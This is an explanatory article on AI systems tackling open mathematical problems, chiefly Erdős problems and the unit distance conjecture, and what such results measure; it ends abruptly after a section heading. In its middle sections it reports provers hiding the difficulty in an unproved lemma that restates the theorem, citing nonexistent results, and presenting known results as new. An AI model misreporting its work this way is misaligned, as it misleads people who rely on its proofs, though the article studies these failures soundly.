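# Does solving open mathematical problems with AI have practical value, and what does it measure?

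## What counts as solving an open problem, and the three kinds of value claimed for it

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question to which nobody has published an answer. AI systems have settled a large number of them since late 2025. Many are questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which had attracted almost no attention. The Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved since 1859, is at the other extreme. Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about what such results are worth, partly because "solved" covers several different achievements and partly because people want different things from a solution.

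### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

A conjecture is a statement that someone proposes as true but cannot prove. For example, the expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53. Someone who checked only those cases might conjecture that it gives a prime for every whole number n. But at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That one case is a counterexample, and it disproves the conjecture no matter how many other cases fit.

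Checking individual cases, however many, cannot prove a conjecture about every whole number. Proving that n² + n + 41 is odd for every whole number n requires an argument that covers all n at once. Since n² + n equals n × (n + 1), and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, the product is even, and adding 41 makes it odd. A proof and a disproof both count as solving a conjecture.

Finding the number 40 takes some searching, while checking it takes one multiplication. Researchers call this difference a generator–verifier gap. Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved questions from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, depends on it: each question comes with a verifier, a program that tests whether a proposed answer is right. Most open problems offer no such shortcut, as Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out, because they ask for a proof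 of a general statement. (Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI; Thomas Bloom is a mathematician at the University of Manchester.)

### What a computer check settles

Traditionally, other mathematicians judge a proof by reading it. They can now also write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Rewriting a statement or a proof in such a language is called formalization. The claim about odd numbers looks like this:

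```
theorem always_odd (n : ℕ) : Odd (n * (n + 1) + 41) := by
  sorry
```

The first line states the claim for every natural number n. The word "sorry" stands in for the missing proof. To solve the problem, a person or an AI system replaces "sorry" with a proof. Here, the proof is one line combining two facts from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, namely that n × (n + 1) is even and that an even number plus an odd number is odd. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then checks that every step follows from the axioms. Google DeepMind maintains a public collection of 7,559 statements in this form, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Under the rules in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a solution counts only if the kernel accepts it with no "sorry" left and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

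The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but only a person can judge whether that statement expresses the intended question. The collection's maintainers have corrected 291 statements that did not. Almost half of the errors were translation mistakes, such as a missing condition, and another third came from Lean's conventions. For instance, one definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required an odd coefficient at every position. Lean treats the positions above a polynomial's highest power as holding zeros, and zero is even, so no polynomial could qualify. When the maintainers audited 100 statements from one of their test sets, they found at least 14 that did not match their sources, though only three of these made the task easier than intended.

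The issue came up in November 2025 with one of the first announcements, a Lean proof of Erdős problem 124 by Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic. Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on a Lean forum, whether this was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody should first confirm that the formal statement was correct. The statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

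Even a faithful statement may capture only part of a problem. A Google DeepMind team ran an AI agent on 353 formalized Erdős statements and reported in May 2026 that the agent had resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine to seven problems and regard four of those as unambiguously resolved. The answer to one of the other three depends on which technical meaning of "density" is used. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, but the question is still open under a third.

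Fidelity does not settle whether a result is new or whether it matters. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, stresses that a machine-checked proof does not settle these questions either.

### Erdős, Bloom's website and the harder lists

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed problems on his travels, in letters and in more than a thousand papers, and offered cash prizes for many of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the prizes ranged from $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he thought important or hard, and a foundation in Iowa has promised to pay them. Nautilus' *Cash for Math* (2017) counted only a handful of claims in the two decades after his death.

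Bloom began gathering the questions in early 2023, at first for his own use, and put them on erdosproblems.com. He hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". In August 2025 he added a comment section, and a community of professionals and amateurs formed around it. By August 2026 the site held 1,217 problems, of which 652 were open, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems counted 1,221 problems in the site's database as of 17 October, 645 of them open or unresolved.

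The site gave AI companies a large supply of precise questions, mostly in number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), where language models do comparatively well. The problems' difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude", according to the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*.

People who want a higher bar therefore appeal to shorter lists. Bloom has picked out 68 of the hardest open conjectures on his own site. The best-known list is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000:

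- The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out.
- P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.
- The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions.
- The Poincaré conjecture gives a test for recognising the three-dimensional sphere: every loop drawn in it shrinks to a point.
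- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture relates the number of rational solutions of certain cubic equations to the behaviour of an associated function.
- The Hodge conjecture concerns which features of a geometric shape come from smaller shapes that polynomial equations define.
- The Yang–Mills problem asks for a rigorous foundation for the quantum theories of particle physics, including a proof that their lightest particle has positive mass.

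Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002–2003. The other six Millennium Prize Problems were still open when AI systems began to settle research problems. Even for these problems, "solved" needs a careful definition. The official Navier–Stokes statement lists four alternatives, and OpenAI's proof of September 2026 establishes two of them.

### Benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems under stated conditions to compare them. Most benchmarks are known-answer tests, whose makers already have the solutions. Such a test no longer separates good systems from better ones once they all pass it. One system has solved 243 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a set of competition and course-level statements.

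Tests with known answers also suffer from contamination, meaning that a model's training text may contain all or most of a problem's solution. A correct answer may then reflect memory rather than reasoning, and an outsider can seldom tell which. Open problems avoid the worst of this because the training text cannot contain a solution that nobody had written down before training ended.

The argument covers only complete solutions, since a model may have read partial results or a technique that needs one small change. Tao's July 2026 lecture, published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), treats contamination as a matter of degree, and Adamczewski and Bloom add that recombining known methods can itself be legitimate research. Some problems are also labelled "open" by mistake. DeepMind's maintainers froze a random sample of 100 open statements and later moved 17 of them to the solved category;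 three of the 17 had answers in the literature all along. Openness also stops protecting against contamination once a solution is published, because the solution can enter the next model's training data. Epoch AI therefore plans to exclude, for each later model, any problem solved before that model's training ended.

### Three claims about value

Adamczewski and Bloom make the *measurement claim*, that solved open problems measure what AI can do. They write that success on such problems "directly measures what we ultimately want to know", which is whether AI can push a research field forward. Bloom's support is conditional. He had earlier criticised using his whole website as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI solved there were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. The claim is strongest when evaluators choose problems that specialists have tried and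 failed to solve, fix the list in advance, give every model the same budget and report every failure.

Company announcements rarely meet that standard. Adamczewski and Bloom list five faults in them, four of which they take from Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out what share of attempted problems the model solved. They often leave out the cost. They do not make clear how far mathematicians steered the model, or how much of the solution was already in print. The fifth fault is that nobody runs different models on the same problems. For these reasons, even a correct proof can be poor evidence of how the model would do on the next problem. The DeepMind run on 353 statements is more informative than most announcements because the number of attempts is known, which gives a success rate of about 2.5 per cent (nine of 353).

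The *effects claim* is that solving open problems leads to benefits outside mathematics. OpenAI (2026) made this claim on 20 May, when it announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The company argued that a model's ability to keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant areas of knowledge is also useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. Benefits could also come from someone using the result itself, but that would need separate evidence.

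Evidence that a result has been used would be an algorithm, product or technical standard that somebody changed because of the theorem, preferably with a measured gain. A few months without such a change prove little, since mathematical results have often taken decades to find an application. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a borderline case. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked with ChatGPT to prove that a method Yurii Nesterov devised in 1983 for finding the lowest point of a function converges. Finding such points is central to training neural networks. The proof gives users of the method a guarantee but doesn't change the method, so it is only weak support for the claim that solving open problems has practical effects.

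Evidence that the ability is useful elsewhere would be models improving at software, laboratory science or medicine as they improve at mathematics. OpenAI's case is stronger because its model was general-purpose. A specialised system such as DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which works in a restricted language for geometry, could get much better without any effect on other fields. But OpenAI also calls mathematics a clear testbed because its problems are precise and its proofs can be checked, which is a reason for doubt. Medicine and most of engineering have nothing like the proof-checking software Lean, and an ability that depends on exact checking may not work there.

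The *technique claim* is that the value lies in the mathematics itself, in new methods and in checked proofs that others can build on. Bloom makes this claim too. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), he judges an AI proof by asking "has this taught us something new about the problem?" The idea is older than AI, and *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) draws it from the geometer William Thurston, who held that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding, not just on producing formal arguments. Daniel Litt, one of Bloom's co-authors, distinguished this kind of value from measurement when he called the unit distance result the first autonomous AI result he found exciting "in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator".

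Evidence for the technique claim comes from what mathematicians do with a proof after it is announced. They may digest it, which means understanding it, simplifying it and fitting it into the theory of their field. They may then use its method on other problems, or add its lemmas to Mathlib for others to reuse. If nobody can explain the proof, or nobody uses its method again, that counts against the claim even if Lean has verified the proof.

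### Chronology

Ryu's proof dates from October 2025, and the forum thread on Aristotle's proof dates from 30 November. By 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had obtained a solution to Erdős problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. The First Proof challenge took place in February. OpenAI announced the unit distance result on 20 May, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July, and OpenAI announced results on ten further problems on 1 August. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September and hundreds of further results on 6 October. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists a Retraction Watch report of 8 October on withdrawals from the 6 October release, and a Scientific American report of 20 November on an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

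## The Erdős problems website: what a count of solved problems shows

From October 2025, AI companies, hobbyists and journalists used the number of Erdős problems solved by AI as an informal score for the technology. The number rose quickly, but it combined new proofs with solutions found in old papers and answers to versions of the problems that Erdős did not intend.

### Solutions in old papers

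In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 on Bloom's website, which looked too easy to still be open. In the past he would have searched Google for an earlier solution, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to one. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. OpenAI announced the ten finds the same month.

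The website had listed all ten problems as open, so it was easy to mistake the finds for new proofs. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of the label in which "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a published solution without finding one. A problem could be listed as open even if nobody had tried to solve it.

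Others made the same mistake in good faith. In December, Quanta Magazine reports, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, believing it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

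By early February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved", according to a public wiki that Tao started. Scientific American described most of this help as literature search. The website had changed the status of 111 problems in the 20 months to August 2025, and some of those were also rediscoveries. The pace therefore rose from five or six problems a month to about 25, mainly because searching had become easier.

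Only a small share of the 100 were new results that a model had found by itself, and careful observers counted them differently. Feng and colleagues listed ten in early February, eight full solutions and two partial ones. Scientific American, which counted only original proofs produced with little human input, reported at least two.

### Problem 728

One of the ten was problem 728, which Barreto and Price worked on after the mistake over 333. It concerns factorials (5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If two whole numbers a and b add up to n, then a! × b! divides n! exactly. Erdős and three co-authors asked how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! only has to divide n! multiplied by the factorial of the excess. For example, with a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, the excess is 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 does divide 6! × 2! = 1,440. Without further conditions the question has trivial answers, because if a equals n,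 the two products are identical for any b.

The website's wording was vague about such conditions. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro had sketched and Aristotle had turned into Lean. It answered only one reading of the question, and forum participants agreed to call it a partial result. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument also covered the version they now thought Erdős had intended. The model replied that it did, and Aristotle produced a Lean proof on 6 January. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, worked with ChatGPT to turn the Lean code back into a readable proof.

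The excess can be as large as any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n while a and b both stay well below n. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that k is the excess. The question is then whether the binomial coefficient "m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m", which one can check prime by prime. By a classical theorem of Ernst Kummer, a prime p divides "2m choose m" as many times as there are carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and adding 11 to itself produces two carries, so 2 divides "6 choose 3", which is 20, exactly twice.

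The proof therefore needs a number m that produces many carries for every prime up to 2k, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. Larger primes need no such conditions. A counting argument then shows that for any sufficiently large number M, at least one m between M and 2M works, because the values that fail for at least one of these primes are too few to fill the interval.

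The answer was new, but Carl Pomerance had used the same idea about carries in 2015 to show that, for any fixed k, m + k divides "2m choose m" for almost every m. The AI proof lets k grow with m and handles a larger divisor. When forum participants asked Pomerance about it, he replied that a modification of his own argument would give a similar result, and he soon wrote it up. Tao called 728 a milestone because the AI had worked more or less autonomously and nobody had found the result in print, but he noted that similar results with similar proofs existed.

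AI systems solved problems 729 and 401 within the following week, and forum participants noticed that the argument for 728, with small changes, solves both. Sothanaphan shows that all three follow from one general theorem, so a single argument, already familiar, added three to the count of solved problems.

The result also depended on how Barreto and Price prompted the model. GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was. A count that includes such solutions therefore measures the model's ability and its users' prompting skill together.

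### DeepMind's sweep of 700 problems

A systematic run gives a better idea of how often a model fails. From 2 to 9 December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all of the roughly 700 problems the website then listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that checks draft proofs in ordinary language, and the team's mathematicians graded the answers that passed. Feng and colleagues published the number left at each stage.

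| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that graders could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Mathematically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Answers not found in the literature | 4 | 0.6% |

More than two thirds of the 200 graded answers were fundamentally flawed, although they had passed Aletheia's own check. Fifty others were correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one. In most of these cases, Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term because it had not been given the definitions the website uses. In others, the website or Erdős himself had misstated the problem. For example, the website had copied problem 75 accurately from one of his papers, but his wording was flawed.

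Nine of the 13 meaningful answers were not new. For five problems, Aletheia pointed to a published solution. For the other four, it worked out solutions that people later found were already in the literature. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors apparently didn't realize it. The team searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign of copying, but the model could still have absorbed the solutions in training, a risk the team calls "subconscious plagiarism".

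Of the four new answers, the solution to problem 652 follows immediately from a known theorem, and those to 654 and 1040 settle only part of each problem. Problem 654 asks whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must lie at nearly n different distances from the others. Aletheia placed points at powers of 2 along one axis and powers of 3 along the other, in both directions. No four of these points lie on a circle, yet every point lies at fewer than three quarters of n different distances from the others. The construction is so simple that the team wondered how carefully Erdős had thought the question through. They judged that none of the four answers would make a research paper by itself.

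The last row of the table is the least certain. The team once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as team members and outside experts found that more of them had already been published. Checking for earlier solutions and for each problem's intended meaning took longer than checking the mathematics. Jiang and colleagues add that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in existing papers and the 700 include problems that were never really open.

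### The dispute over problem 1051

The DeepMind team considered Problem 1051 the most interesting of the four. Erdős and Ronald Graham posed it in 1980. It concerns increasing lists of whole numbers that grow at least as fast as repeated squaring, such as 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. If you multiply each number by the next and add up the reciprocals of these products, must the total be irrational, meaning that it does not equal any fraction of whole numbers?

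Aletheia showed that the sum must be irrational. If it were a fraction with denominator q, then multiplying the remainder of the sum, from the nth term onwards, by q and by each of the first n numbers on the list would give a positive whole number. This sets a minimum size for the remainder. But the same assumption forces the numbers to grow at a steady rate, and at that rate the remainder soon falls below the minimum, which is a contradiction.

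This proof comes from a second run. Five mathematicians marked the answer from the first run, and four accepted it. The fifth marked it wrong because Aletheia had supported an important deduction only by citing "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences", which the fifth thought too loose to count as a proof. The other four thought this standard enough. Discussion did not settle the disagreement, so for this problem alone the team published the second answer instead.

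Barreto later formalized the solution in Lean. Barreto and several colleagues, with further help from Aletheia, also generalized the result in a research paper, which the system described in *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalized in 8,513 lines. These formalizations settle that the theorem is true, but the dispute was about whether a particular text proved it. A later Lean proof cannot show how many skipped steps a grader should have accepted in that text. When people grade proofs, the score depends partly on how strict they are.

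In the Lean forum thread *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, Asher (2026) was surprised that DeepMind had used human graders at all. Barreto, who had worked on the study, replied that he had pushed for formalization but the team had rejected it because of the effort needed to check the formal statements. Joseph Myers thought that AI systems could separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones by formalizing their own work, but would be much less help in deciding whether the correct ones had proved anything interesting.

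### AlphaProof Nexus and the unit of counting

Another DeepMind team started from formal statements. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, the agent the team ran on 353 Erdős statements. A user gives it a Lean statement without a proof. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro then draft proofs and revise them using Lean's error messages. They can pass smaller steps to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system for olympiad problems. A cheaper model ranks the drafts so that the search can build on the most promising ones.

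When the team examined a sample of failures, it found that the agent often moved the difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, and that it sometimes relied on "established" results that did not exist. Such errors can mislead a human reader, but Lean rejects them. Formal checking therefore removed the stage at which most of Aletheia's answers had failed. It still could not establish what a problem was intended to mean. Because "density" was ambiguous, people had to amend the wording of problems 125 and 741 before the agent tried them again.

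The agent's nine resolved statements belong to seven numbered problems, because two of the statements are parts of problem 12 and two are parts of problem 741. Tsoukalas and colleagues mark two of the nine as variants of the listed problem, one of which Erdős never posed. Adamczewski and Bloom's stricter count is four, so the same run can be scored as nine, seven or four. Dividing seven or four by 353 would not give a valid success rate, because the 353 are statements, some of which belong to the same problem.

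Counting ideas gives yet another total. Problem 12, from 1970, asks how dense an infinite set of whole numbers can be if no member divides the sum of two larger members. The agent answered both parts of the problem with the same kind of construction, which joins widely separated blocks of numbers.

The choice of list also affects the score. The same agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, or about 9 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent of the Erdős statements. It also solved two of four open problems in algebraic geometry, one of which had been well known for about 15 years. None of these success rates measures the agent's general mathematical ability.

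The reported cost of a few hundred dollars per problem leaves out most of what the team spent on the 344 statements that the agent failed to resolve. A simpler agent, with only Gemini and Lean, also solved all nine problems when the team tested it afterwards, but it cost more on the hardest ones. The team did not run the simpler agent on the other 344, so its success rate on the full list is unknown. Versions with smaller models solved none of the nine.

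The agent's result with the clearest follow-up came from outside the Erdős problems and concerned an algorithm for minimizing one quantity while maximizing another. The agent searched for a schedule of step sizes and a proof at the same time, and found a schedule for which it could prove faster convergence than anyone had before. Other researchers have already extended this result, which is better evidence of mathematical value than one more solved problem in the count.

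### Problem 1196 and Tao's trade-off

In January 2026 Tao said that in the results so far, the more of the work an AI system had done, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. Fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and for many of them somebody later found a very similar result in the literature. Problem 728 and most of DeepMind's four new answers fit this description.

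Problem 1196 fits it much less well. Price obtained the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and in May he and Barreto published a paper on it with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University and four others. The problem is about primitive sets, collections of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. One way to measure such a set is to add up 1/(a × log a) over all its members a. The prime numbers give the largest possible total, about 1.64. Problem 1196 asks whether the total can stay noticeably above 1 when every member of the set is very large, and the answer is no.

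The new element was a random process, named "von Mangoldt chains" in the paper's title. The von Mangoldt function assigns log p to each power of a prime p and zero to every other number. Its values at the divisors of n add up to log n, so after division by log n they can serve as probabilities. The process starts from a very large number and repeatedly divides by a prime power chosen with these probabilities. Each number in the chain divides the one before, so a chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set, and the members' chances of appearing add up to at most 1. With a suitable random start, the chance that a large number a appears is close to 1/(a × log a), which gives the bound.

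The paper also covers two related problems. Problem 164 concerns the record total of 1.64, and problem 1217 concerns infinite chains of numbers in which each divides the next. Several groups have formalized parts of the paper. An agent from the company Math Inc. needed about 4,000 lines of Lean for 1196, and *LeanMarathon* reports a formalization of all three problems. We would expect this kind of reuse if the technique claim is right, although mathematicians did much of the extending and explaining.

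Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify such solutions. He gives a chatbot's answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot for criticism and repeats this until the answer looks workable, and Barreto helps him find mathematicians to check it. Bloom was surprised that most new results up to then had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from the companies' stronger internal models.

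A few weeks later, an internal OpenAI model autonomously disproved the unit distance conjecture (problem 90), a far more important result. Tao's trade-off therefore described the models of January 2026 accurately, but it held for autonomous work for only about four months. Still, the best of five models tested by September solved 3 per cent of the 68 problems on Bloom's curated list, so hard problems have not become routine.

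### Bloom's objection to the raw list

Bloom objects to using his whole website as a benchmark because its problems differ hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people have put into them. A count of solved problems gives the unit distance conjecture, which experts had worked on for decades, the same weight as a question that Erdős mentioned once and nobody tried afterwards.

DeepMind's own study supports him. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult, and that the right expert could have easily dealt with any of them, except possibly 1051. Many AI solutions also turned out to be in print already, which rarely happens with human work. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the solutions being so simple that nobody would have paid attention if a person had found them. Carlo Pagano,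 who worked on the study, told Scientific American that it was important to test AI on problems of broader interest too.

The list still has advantages as a test. Scientific American calls it a useful benchmark because it contains so many problems. The problems also vary enough in difficulty that a weak system can solve something while a strong one still has plenty left to attempt. Because the discussion is public, people correct mistakes quickly. The false claim about problem 333 lasted a few hours, and a participant known as KoishiChan has repeatedly found earlier solutions to problems that AI was supposedly the first to solve.

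These advantages make the website a good place to notice when AI does something for the first time, such as solving a problem autonomously or finding a new method, but they do not make the total meaningful. Tao's wiki records activity and does not give a success rate. The pool of problems also changes. Between early 2026 and August, the number of solved problems rose from 483 to 565, but the number of open ones fell by only about 44 because Bloom kept adding new entries. Some of the strongest human solvers have also withdrawn. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because he no longer saw any point. If others do the same, AI's share of the solutions will grow even if the models do not improve.

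### Literature search as a practical benefit

The October 2025 finds were disappointing as proofs but immediately useful as search results, because mathematicians could avoid spending time on questions that somebody had already answered. Search engines had often missed these answers because the papers did not mention Erdős or use his wording. A language model can identify a remark in a paper on another subject that answers the question, as Aletheia did with several of its finds.

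Such a find is also fairly easy to check. A mathematician opens the cited paper and sees whether it contains the theorem and whether the theorem answers the question. This is usually quicker than checking a long new proof, and it is a form of the generator–verifier gap. The check is still necessary because models get references wrong. In its solution to problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that the team could not find. A 1998 paper contained a similar theorem with different exponents, and the team had to correct the argument.

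Models are much less reliable at showing that no solution has been published. No search can prove this, and AI solvers repeatedly presented known results as new. For the DeepMind team, this made literature search both one of the main benefits of the exercise and its largest burden. Feng and colleagues warn that claims about AI speeding up science tend to count the time saved and leave out the hours people spent checking, correcting and looking for earlier sources. Nobody has published a full account of both for the Erdős problems.

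The benefit probably extends beyond this website. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that a model had once or twice pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on, and he rejected the description "just a search engine". Researchers often need to find a relevant theorem in an unfamiliar field, even when their problem is neither famous nor open. This is the best-supported practical gain from the first months of AI work on the Erdős problems, although the evidence consists of individual finds and researchers' own accounts, not measurements of the time saved.

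## The unit distance conjecture: a solution valued for its technique

An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and within weeks mathematicians were using its method on other problems. The bound it proved has no practical use, so the case is a good test of the claim that solutions to open problems are valuable for their techniques.

### The problem and Erdős's grid

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. For four points the answer is five. Two equilateral triangles that share a side, with all sides of length 1, have four corners and five sides between them. Each side joins a pair of corners at distance 1, and the remaining pair is about 1.73 apart. All six pairs can't be at distance 1, because a fourth point at distance 1 from all three corners of a triangle would have to lie outside the plane, like the tip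 of a pyramid.

Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest possible number of pairs at distance 1 grows as the number of points, n, increases. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance in the grid. A grid point has only four neighbours at distance 1, but it has 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions. Dividing every coordinate by √65 turns those distances into 1. In larger grids, the square of the chosen distance can be a sum of two squares in more ways, so the number of neighbours per point keeps rising, though very slowly. The total number of pairs is about n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant. As n grows, c/log log n shrinks towards zero.

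Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. If he was right, even n^1.001 pairs would be impossible once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit is much higher, at about n^(4/3), which Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984. Erdős offered $300, and later $500, for either a proof or a disproof. On 16 April 2026 Bloom put the problem on a list of his top ten, partly to answer people who had concluded from the early AI solutions that all Erdős problems were trivial.

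### How the model disproved it

OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its proof. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many problems the collection contained or how many the model failed to solve, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it. Most experts believed the conjecture was true, but the model spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample.

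Its starting point was Erdős's grid. Each grid point (a, b) can be written as a Gaussian integer, a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Two points are √65 apart if their difference, multiplied by its mirror image (a − bi for a + bi), equals 65. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 and 13 are not prime, since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a suitable difference: (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime that factors this way doubles the number of choices. Erdős's gain fades because each one also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to grow, and the available primes get larger.

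The model kept the set of primes fixed and enlarged the number system, whereas Erdős had used more and more primes within one system. It worked with number fields, which extend the fractions with further numbers. Adding i and √3, for instance, gives numbers of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3, which have four coordinates, so this field has degree 4. In a suitable field of degree D, a single prime can break into D factors, which form D/2 mirror pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(D/2) choices, so raising the degree gives more choices without adding primes.

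The integers of such a field form a grid, or lattice, in a space of D dimensions, but in the plane they crowd together without limit. The proof takes the lattice points in a bounded region of that space and projects them onto a plane. It uses fields in which a number at distance 1 from zero in one such projection is at distance 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a lattice point moves its projection by exactly 1 and the point itself only a little, so the new point usually stays within the region and the two projections form a unit pair.

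Adding dimensions helps because it multiplies a small advantage. Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, explains this with the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}, whose members have 26 distinct sums and 25 distinct differences. Lists of d numbers from this set have 26^d sums and 25^d differences, so the ratio of sums to differences grows without limit as d increases. In the unit distance proof, each added dimension multiplies the number of points, n, by one fixed factor and the number of partners at distance 1 from each point by another. If these factors were 1,000 and 1.1, every set in the sequence would have about n^1.0138 pairs, because 1.1 is about 1,000^0.0138. The conjecture rules out an exponent that stays a fixed amount above 1 as n grows.

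The second factor is hard to keep above 1. As the degree grows, the lattice usually becomes sparser, as measured by a quantity called the discriminant. Unique factorization also tends to fail. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Choosing one factor from each pair may then give no actual number. Mathematicians sort the choices into classes so that any two choices in the same class together give a usable number. If there are far more choices than classes, at least one class must contain many choices. The discriminant also limits the number of classes, so the proof needs fields of ever higher degree whose discriminants grow slowly and in which the chosen primes still break up completely.

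Class field theory provides these fields. It describes certain extensions of a number field, and how primes break up in them, using only information about the original field. Repeating the extension builds a tower of fields. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed that some of these towers never end, and their discriminants grow slowly enough for this purpose. By their test, a tower is infinite if d basic symmetries generate all the others and satisfy at most d²/4 independent relations. Requiring a prime to break up completely adds one relation. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, the tower has five basic symmetries and at most six relations, even after the prime 101 is required to break up completely. Six is less than 25/4, so the tower never ends, and it gives infinitely many point sets.

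Mathematicians checked this proof by reading it, and Lean has since confirmed most of it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line formalization that assumes only two earlier theorems, both about these towers.

### Why the bound has no direct use

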